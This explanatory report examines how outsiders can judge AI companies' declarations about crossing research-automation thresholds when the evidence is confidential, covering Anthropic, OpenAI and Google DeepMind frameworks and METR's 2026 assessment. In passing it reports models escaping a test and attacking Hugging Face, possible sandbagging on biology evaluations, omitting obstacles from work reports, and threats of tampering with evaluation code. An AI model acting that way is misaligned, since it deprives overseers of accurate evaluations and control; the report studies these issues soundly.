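# Declaring AI capability thresholds on confidential or classified evidence

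## What is being declared, and why the evidence is secret

AI research automation means AI systems doing a growing share, and potentially all, of the work of building better AI systems. This work includes writing training code, watching experiments and deciding which ideas get computing time. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, noted after an expert workshop in July 2025 that AI developers already use their own models for part of this work, often before those models are available to the public. Some observers expect capabilities to accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the systems, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET advised preparing despite this disagreement, since the change could come as a "major strategic surprise".

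AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company or government has said in advance that something must change, such as its security or release plans. A declaration is a formal public statement that a model or developer has or has not crossed such a threshold. For AI research automation, almost all the evidence that could support a declaration is inside the companies, which have reasons to keep it private. Everyone else has to decide how far to believe a declaration without seeing the evidence for it.

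Inconsistent definitions of "recursive self-improvement" make this harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* uses the term for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involvement. If coding agents speed up work on the next model while researchers are still involved, that counts under OpenAI's definition but not the newspaper's. An announcement that "self-improvement has begun" therefore means little until someone ties it to a particular threshold.

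### Three companies' thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the most exact wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will consider its threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration". The rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects must be double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

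Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer moving at double speed makes an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain that comes from doubling nine. Its acceleration factor, the number of times faster capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period, is 2. Anthropic warns against confusing this with a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers found the earlier wording unclear.

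The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or, after the fact, by a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so these definitions may change. OpenAI has already declared one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to have reached the High level, as Zvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

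Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, also has two levels. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "automation level 1" when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

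All three companies describe full automation in similar terms, but they differ widely on speed. Anthropic's threshold is a speedup by a factor of 2, OpenAI's Critical threshold is a factor of 5, and Google DeepMind gives no number. OpenAI measures against 2024, Google DeepMind against "historical rates", and Anthropic against the best sustained period before AI contributed much. A laboratory moving at three times its old pace could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's. A company that declares it has crossed a threshold therefore needs to say which threshold it means and which years it is using as a baseline.

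These thresholds share a second difficulty that most tests of dangerous knowledge avoid. An outside laboratory with access to a model can ask it about pathogens and grade the answers, but it can't find out by questioning the model whether the developer moved twice as fast last year, or why. Google DeepMind explicitly reserves the right to judge these thresholds partly from information about its own progress, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. For misuse, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a capability.

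### What could show a crossing

Scores for unreleased models come first because a developer's newest systems are the ones doing the research. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. Public release dates also lag behind the work. However, scores measure only the pace of progress, not its cause.

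Usage logs give more direct evidence of the cause. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 in October. These are real measurements, but staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose differently as the models improve. A rising success rate can therefore reflect better agents or a different mix of tasks, and heavy spending shows only that researchers find the agents worth using when the company is paying.

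Staff surveys are easy to run but hard to interpret. OpenAI asked employees what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In informal polls on Anthropic's office chat system, staff estimated that they were working up to 12 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, treated those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little effort, and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait three weeks for a training run.

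Records of computing power and headcount let an analyst rule out other explanations for faster progress. If a company doubled its pace of progress while also doubling its research staff and tripling its chips, automation may have had little to do with it. Anthropic's threshold requires that the doubling be plausibly due to automation, so it can't be applied without these figures.

The most telling evidence would be a record of who had which idea, because a model that thinks of experiments is closer to replacing researchers than one that only runs experiments people designed. OpenAI asked its staff about this for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays their answer that the key ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all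 the main ideas. Some pre-training specialists said they had worked out solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited it with suggesting important ideas. These accounts were given after the fact by people with a personal stake in the answer. Dated notebooks and chat logs would be better evidence, but they would also be a history of how the company builds its models.

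Most of this reaches the public only when a company volunteers it. CSET called the flow of such information "patchy" and found that the early transparency laws did not focus on indicators of AI research automation. OpenAI has since argued that governments should require laboratories to track and report them. CSET also doubted that more data would end the argument, because people with different theories of how AI research works can interpret the same numbers differently. Anthropic warns in its policy that by the time a developer reaches this threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that key evidence could be suspect because the systems might have manipulated it.

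Outsiders have struggled to judge whether a model crossed a threshold even when the relevant event was public, and a speed-up in research leaves no victim to report it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, outside experts could not agree on whether the models had crossed the company's Critical line for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted one of them, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, as saying that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works".

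### Four reasons for secrecy

Evidence is confidential if a company withholds it as a trade secret or because publishing it could do harm. It is classified if a government restricts it by law to people with a security clearance. Companies and governments keep evidence secret for four separate reasons.

The most obvious reason to keep the evidence secret is its commercial value. Rivals would benefit from knowing how large a model is, what it cost and which training methods worked. Anthropic lists intellectual property among its reasons for redaction, and it bars outside reviewers from disclosing details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size".

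One reason for secrecy is hazard, the claim that publication would make the world more dangerous by helping others develop AI faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both this reason and a commercial one for the heavy cuts to METR's assessment, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that disclosing what drives the speed-up in AI development would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both may well be true, but an outsider can't tell which reason led to the cuts, because a company that cared only about its rivals would cut the same lines and could offer the same public-spirited explanation.

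A developer may also need to keep test questions secret because published questions end up in training data, and later models score well by having seen the answers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an internal cybersecurity evaluation for this reason. This justifies hiding the questions and the grading key, but not the score.

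Protecting intelligence sources is mainly a government reason for secrecy. If an agency knows how far a foreign laboratory has progressed, publishing this may expose the person or intercepted communication that supplied the information. Anthropic's policy does allow redactions to comply with "national security restrictions", so a company's report can also contain classified material. A company's own usage logs, however, do not expose intelligence sources. A classified cyber benchmark would be secret both to keep its questions out of training data and to hide what an agency knows about weak points in real systems.

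| Evidence | Reasons that fit | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Commercial value; protection of the test | Well for the test questions, less well for the scores, which mostly reveal what is coming |
| Usage logs and task success rates | Commercial value; hazard | Well where logs show which ways of working pay off, poorly for totals, which OpenAI publishes |
| Staff surveys | Commercial value | Poorly, unless answers describe methods; privacy covers the names |
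| Computing power and headcount | Commercial value | Well, since they show costs and plans |
| Records of who had which idea | Commercial value; hazard | Very well, since the ideas are the recipe |
| A government's knowledge of foreign laboratories | Protection of intelligence sources | Very well |

In the table, staff surveys are the easiest evidence to publish but among the weakest, while the records that could best show whether AI caused a speed-up are the ones with the strongest case for secrecy. This fits METR's account that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

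### What an outsider should believe

Someone who can't see the evidence can still reason about the declaration itself. Bayes' rule describes how. Write T for "the threshold really has been crossed" and D for "the company declares a crossing". Then

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / [P(T) × P(D | T) + P(not T) × P(D | not T)]

The left side is how strongly an outsider should believe the claim after hearing the declaration. It depends on how strongly they believed it before, P(T), and on how often the company would make the declaration if the claim were true and if it were false.

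The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's AI has crossed a capability threshold. They expect the company to declare a crossing 80% of the time if one has happened and 20% of the time if none has. Out of 1,000 such situations, 300 involve a real crossing, and the company declares 240 of them. It also declares a crossing in 140 of the other 700. Since 240 of the 380 declarations are correct, a declaration should raise the outsider's belief from 30% to about 63%. The company stays silent in the remaining 620 situations, 60 of which involve a real crossing, so silence should lower the belief from 30% to about 10%.

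A reviewer who catches most of the mistakes and exaggerations might cut false declarations from 20% to 5%. Only 35 of the 700 cases without a crossing would then produce a declaration, and a declaration would raise belief to about 87%. If the company instead announced every real crossing but false declarations stayed at 20%, belief would reach only 68%. Checking for false claims therefore does more than candour to make a declaration believable. Candour makes silence more informative, because a company that announces every real crossing is silent only when there has been none.

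No outsider knows these two rates. Someone who thinks the company would announce a crossing whether or not it had happened should stay at 30%, however emphatic the press release is. Much of the dispute over secret evidence is about these rates, and incentives affect both.

A company that admits its model has crossed a threshold can take on burdensome duties. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it requires safeguards during development as well for a Critical one. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at each of its levels and concedes that the highest may bring "substantial innovation costs". Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold and the public version is heavily redacted. It has also promised that, if it is clearly in the lead, it will delay development as needed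 until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These duties give a company a reason to find that a supposed doubling was only a factor of 1.8, or that automation's part in it was not "substantial". However, the duties are weaker than they first appear. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Google DeepMind says that the whole field must adopt its top security level.

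A crossing can also be worth money, because it suggests that a company's models are good enough to build their successors, which would strongly appeal to investors. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list its shares on Wall Street. That doesn't show the listing was the motive, and McCandlish said the work began earlier in the year in anticipation of faster progress. But readers who are unsure about the motive can't settle the question by examining the evidence. For the same reason, the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to companies certifying themselves. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

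The two incentives do not cancel out. The next table keeps the 30% starting point and varies the rates, again for illustration only.

| Situation | Declares if true | Declares if false | Belief after a declaration | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| A reviewer catches false claims | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |
| Duties discourage only true declarations | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
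| Duties discourage both, false ones more | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

In the last row, the duties are so burdensome that hardly anyone would take them on for publicity. The company therefore doesn't declare most real crossings, but the declarations it does make are more credible than in the starting case. The public learns very little from its silence. If the duties are mild and investors are keen, the false declarations return.

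## Two findings of autumn 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI

Two findings on AI research automation came out in November 2026. On 5 November METR, an outside organisation that Anthropic had allowed to examine its pace of progress, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably behind most of the speed-up. Anthropic had not yet said whether it had crossed its threshold. On 17 November OpenAI declared, based on its own tests and judgement, that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement in its own framework.

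### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, lists what Anthropic let them see. They saw figures from pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. They also saw how much computing power each area of training used, internal models' test scores, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. They interviewed the staff responsible as well.

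The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of a capabilities index created by the research group Epoch AI. Such an index combines the results of several tests into one score, so an analyst can plot models from different years on one chart and measure the slope. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives the invented example of an index that rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, which means the pace has doubled. METR put the slope since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one. The points mean little by themselves, but dividing them by the old slope shows how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR as writing that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October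 2023 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At the low end, Anthropic would have made 18 months of normal progress in a year, and at the high end nearly 34. The interval allows for noise in the scores, but not for the chance that the method was wrong. Thomas notes that the estimate varied even more when METR made different choices of method. An analyst has to decide, for example, which models to include and where to split the line into "before" and "after". With only a year of data after the split, a few strong models can change the slope considerably.

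The public has never used some of those models. The Indian Express gives the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for three systems that finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, because METR included newer, unreleased models. Zvi reproduces a chart that shows the internal models as orange points. Those points make the line steeper, but readers can't test the models to check whether the points are in the right place.

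Drawing on more than the index, METR also concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR gave no probability for this range, although Zvi calls it a confidence interval. In the uncutnews.ch reprint, METR attributes its conclusion to most of the people who worked on the project and says that considerable disagreement remained within the team.

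Several other figures were in circulation by November, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's speed-up as of late September | Anthropic, in its system card for Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | The same, with later data | Anthropic, in its system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Slope of the AECI since October 2025, against the slope before | METR |
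| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Most of METR's project team |
| About 12 | How much more productive staff feel with the best internal model | Anthropic employees, in informal polls |

METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too high or too low. The estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that a program or another model can check. Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. A model could improve quickly at checkable tasks while its judgement about which experiment to run next improves slowly, and research needs both.

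The estimate divides the new pace by the pace from 2023 to 2025, so it would also be too high if Anthropic's progress in those years was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% faster than the one METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had at times understated how much the models' practical effects were growing. METR also thought it might be giving too little weight to the chance that automating more research tasks would speed up progress again.

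### How much of it is due to AI

METR first considered the most obvious possible cause of the faster pace. It said it was "confident" that an "acceleration in the scaling of training compute" was not the cause, as quoted by The Indian Express. Anthropic went on using more computing power for each new model, as it always had, and that steady growth helps explain the old pace. To explain a doubled pace, the growth would have had to speed up, and METR found that it hadn't.

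Before looking at the data, METR had a theoretical reason to doubt that the pace could double. New ideas get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on scaling up computing power. If progress clearly accelerated without faster growth in computing power, some other input would have to grow remarkably. Research work done by AI is an obvious candidate, and the interviews and surveys also suggested it. METR guessed roughly that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very uncertain of this figure.

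Ruling out computing power still leaves other explanations. Thomas points out that a company's research methods, data and organisation can all change at the same time as its use of AI. METR itself thought that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. So the main cause may have changed during the year that the slope covers.

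The 80% applies only to the extra progress, which readers can easily miss. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and without it the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore make Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). METR's central figures support the claim that Anthropic is moving twice as fast better than the claim that AI has made it twice as fast.

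The staff polls would support a much larger effect, but METR was right to discount them. According to The Indian Express, staff reported 12-fold productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. No published estimate of the company's overall pace rose by nearly that much. In interviews that help explain the gap, staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and makes few important contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

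METR looked for anything that might slow the acceleration, examining algorithmic progress, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them over the next 12 months. But it also said that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its final view. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public can't see what changed METR's mind or judge whether one more week of data might have changed it again.

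### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings relied significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

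METR responded with a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. It said that either the table or an explanation elsewhere in the text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn that METR relied on a type of evidence, but not what that evidence showed in enough detail to disagree with METR about it.

Being able to disagree matters here because the evidence was ambiguous. In the uncutnews.ch reprint, METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. It concedes that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions of this importance. A trustworthy witness could vouch for a single clear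 number, but when specialists who have seen all the evidence still differ over what it means, outsiders have to trust their interpretation as well as their honesty.

Zvi takes the redactions as a reason to believe METR more. He thinks METR is implying that the published index is only the part of the argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. This may be true, since METR did say that the missing evidence was the most informative. But informative evidence can widen a range as well as narrow it, and METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers who saw only the published part cannot tell how much the hidden part strengthened METR's conclusion and how much it complicated it.

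Sam McCandlish answered for Anthropic on the day of publication. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he is the company's responsible scaling officer, a post named after the policy that contains the threshold. He said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that giving rivals a roadmap would also worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the redactions a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, but that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

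Part of this argument can be tested without seeing the confidential evidence. Redactions meant to slow down other developers should remove methods and leave results. Anthropic let METR publish the overall acceleration, the rough share due to AI and the finding on training compute. This fits McCandlish's account. The bottleneck analysis is a harder case. Knowing that a particular obstacle does not matter could save a rival months of work, but the public would also need that information most to judge whether the pace will double again.

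The other question is how far to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR would lose something if companies stopped inviting it to evaluate their models, which could make it gentler on them.

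But Zvi says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias is less likely to explain its conclusion. This lowers the chance that METR would have reported a doubling if there had been none, but not the chance that Anthropic supplied unrepresentative data.

### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, reading the public version, a private version and other non-public data. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

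This is a more serious problem than the redactions in METR's own report. In November METR published its conclusions without much of its evidence, so a careful reader would reach the right conclusion on weak grounds. The public version in August would have left a careful reader with the wrong impression of how fast Anthropic was moving, and the reader could not have corrected it without documents that only Anthropic and its reviewers had.

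Two explanations fit what METR said. The passages that Anthropic cut may have contained higher estimates than the ones it left in. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been too cautious in both versions, while the other data METR saw supported higher estimates. Publishing a fuller version would fix the first problem, a misleading redaction, but not the second, a mistaken analysis.

Redaction can mislead even if every remaining sentence is true and nobody intends to deceive. Imagine a private report with three estimates of acceleration: 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3. The higher two rely on records of how AI contributed to particular training methods, so the company removes them as trade secrets and the public sees only 1.4. This is likely to happen repeatedly with evidence on AI research automation, because companies have the most reason to protect the most revealing records. If those records indicate a faster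 pace than the weaker evidence does, ordinary redaction will make the pace look slower than it is.

METR's statement partly repaired the damage, because readers who know that a text errs on the low side can revise their estimates upwards. They can't easily tell by how much, though, because the redactions also limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates of the acceleration, as KSL reports. The episode also weakens Anthropic's future reassurances. If one public report understated the acceleration, the lack of a declared crossing in the next is weaker evidence that no crossing has happened.

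### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

McCandlish's statement did not settle this. He promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, along with new safety and security measures. The company planned to sell shares to the public later the same month, in what KSL says could be the largest such offering ever, so prospective investors also had an interest in the answer.

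Others answered before Anthropic did. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work. She compared their report with Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

Her reading is reasonable, but METR's published numbers don't prove it. Full replacement of Anthropic's researchers is clearly not at issue, since McCandlish relayed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. That leaves dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions.

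The condition about causes looks easiest to meet. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and an outside reviewer's guess of 80%, even an uncertain one, is enough. Another question under the policy is whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR saw a considerable risk of this, but had little confidence in its finding that nothing would prevent it.

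The doubling is the difficult part to judge, because METR's central estimate on the index is 1.9 and its interval extends well below and well above 2. A true value slightly above 2 would fit the data about as well as one slightly below it.

The baselines also differ. METR compared the current pace with the overall pace before October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company has sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was 10% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.7.

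Anthropic must also be moving at twice the rate it "would otherwise expect", which could mean either the rate predicted by the earlier trend or the rate Anthropic would manage today without AI. On the first reading, METR's figures put the company close to the threshold. On the second, by the earlier calculation, a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI makes the company only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. With AI's share still at 80%, overall acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 to meet the threshold, which is within METR's range but well above its best guess. The first reading fits the policy better, because the separate requirement that AI cause a substantial part of the speed-up would have little point if the comparison already isolated AI's effect.

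However, the policy counts a rate that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. A company at 1.9 and still accelerating could declare a crossing because it expects to pass 2 soon. Its internal forecasts would then matter more than any past score. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but the public can't use them to check Anthropic's answer.

### OpenAI's High finding

OpenAI made its declaration in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which is dated 17 November and accompanied a product launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and placed the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Zvi quotes the card as calling Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" to meet the threshold. That description would still be true if a model that OpenAI uses only internally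 had reached High months earlier.

Zvi lists the five tests that OpenAI used for what it calls the initial stage. In one, the model is given the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find what went wrong. In another, it has to write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version.

The second stage has three harder tests. In the first, the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. In the second, it has to improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing power. In the third, it builds machine-learning models from competition data, and OpenAI ranks their predictions against reference solutions. Zvi calls the improvement on the first test "a huge jump".

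None of the five tests measures how much the model helps OpenAI's own researchers, which is what the High threshold describes. A model might be very good at speeding up small programs but of little use to someone planning a large experiment. OpenAI therefore has to use judgement to decide from the test scores whether a model has reached the threshold. Its usage figures, such as the doubling in its agents' success on short research tasks, help with that judgement, but they also depend on which tasks staff give the agents. Zvi doubts that the tests are enough by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when combined with a general sense of how the model performs in internal use, which only people inside OpenAI have.

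Drawing the line between Astra and Sol involves a lot of judgement, because which side of the threshold Sol falls on depends on which tests OpenAI considers most relevant to research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Zvi adds that the two are also very close on OpenAI's own capabilities index, although other tests separate them clearly.

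One advantage of OpenAI's declaration over the finding about Anthropic is that OpenAI's model, Astra, is on sale. Outsiders can't rerun the tests that use OpenAI's failed experiments or its chips, but they can give Astra similar problems, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Model 4. Such tests would show what Astra can do, but not how much it helps inside OpenAI.

Zvi names outside evaluators for biological risks (Sequitur Research and SecureBio) and for cybersecurity (the UK's AI Security Institute and the firm Irregular), but mentions none in his account of the self-improvement tests. In biology, OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur's separate evaluation found large improvements. Without an outside evaluator, an equally large disagreement about self-improvement could go unnoticed outside the company.

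OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Zvi suspects that it deliberately underperformed on the biology questions. If a model does this, its developer may miss that it has crossed a threshold, but is unlikely to declare a crossing by mistake. The concern therefore doesn't undermine Astra's High rating. It applies more to findings that a model had not reached a threshold, such as those that placed Sol below High and Astra below Critical.

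OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which could inflate any measure of research success that relies on the agents' own reports. In its threat analysis, OpenAI considers the further possibility that a model alters evaluation code or results, or misleads researchers about experiments.

Zvi credits OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging". But OpenAI seems to have given up fairly little by admitting it, which makes the admission less convincing. It increased its monitoring and its checks on the model's alignment, which Zvi calls "not nothing" but doubts would be enough if it mattered most, and it released Astra the same day. He also reports that OpenAI softened the self-improvement section on launch day, from saying in effect that self-improvement was coming to saying that it might happen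 someday. The edit made the declaration sound less urgent, though the rating did not change.

### Who was persuaded

According to Zvi, METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He changed his own views only slightly, having made the major changes earlier. He put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and thought a naive extrapolation left less than a year before AI could improve itself without people. He was surprised that others were surprised, arguing that people inside the companies had been saying loudly that what they knew was alarming, so outsiders should have expected the internal evidence to look alarming once someone described it.

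He treats insiders' public alarm as a kind of declaration. Such alarm has the same weakness as an official declaration, because employees who own shares in an AI company or believe strongly in its mission might sound excited or worried whether or not the evidence justified it. METR's report gives some reason to think the insiders were describing something real.

Like Zvi, Peter Wildeford stressed that the acceleration is visible in the unreleased models, and he added that companies run their AI with vastly more computing power than the public can. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. He noted that this matched the results of other methods. But his forecast and METR's finding both start from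 data that Anthropic supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's best guess is far higher, but METR also said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. The published evidence suggests that his forecast was too low but does not quite rule it out.

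The most substantial doubt came from Zvi himself after OpenAI's release. In his review of the GPT-6.2 system card, he noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on Epoch's original index, where Anthropic had previously trailed. He thought there was at least some chance that Anthropic's line bent because the company was catching up as its resources grew and its focus shifted. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by doing what the leader has already shown to be possible. Its line would steepen for a while and then settle back to the leader's pace, with no lasting acceleration from AI.

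Catching up would not explain everything METR reported, since staff also described large gains from AI in their own work. But it would mean that AI caused a smaller share of the speed-up, and it would weaken the case that the pace will keep rising. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should slow as it draws level, and OpenAI's should not slow in the same way. If AI is driving the speed-up, progress on OpenAI's internal models should be accelerating too, because its researchers also use AI heavily. Zvi found too few data points on OpenAI's own index to tell whether its latest models were on the old trend or above it. The scores that could settle the question are for models OpenAI has not released.

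## The case for publishing more, and what a redacted summary can carry

If OpenAI published its internal models' scores, anyone could check whether its progress has sped up along with Anthropic's, and Zvi's suspicion that Anthropic was only catching up would be easier to test. Advocates of publishing more think outsiders should be able to check any important finding this way. A declaration on AI research automation may lead legislators to impose new duties and investors to revalue a company, so they think it should rest on evidence that people with no stake in the answer can test. They would let a company keep some of that evidence secret, but it would have to justify each item separately.

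In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the empirical evidence behind a conclusion as possible. She wrote it in a personal capacity, six weeks before METR's November report. She accepts that readers have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but she thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR conceded that its November report did require readers to trust its judgement.

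Her argument starts from how little anyone knows about the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can verify a precise claim, but she thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence before anyone talks of auditing. An auditor also can't usefully confirm a claim about acceleration without a stated baseline.

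Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn each other's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain than company staff from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This last benefit matters most for declarations, because outsiders who never see a reviewer's work can't judge how many false declarations it would catch.

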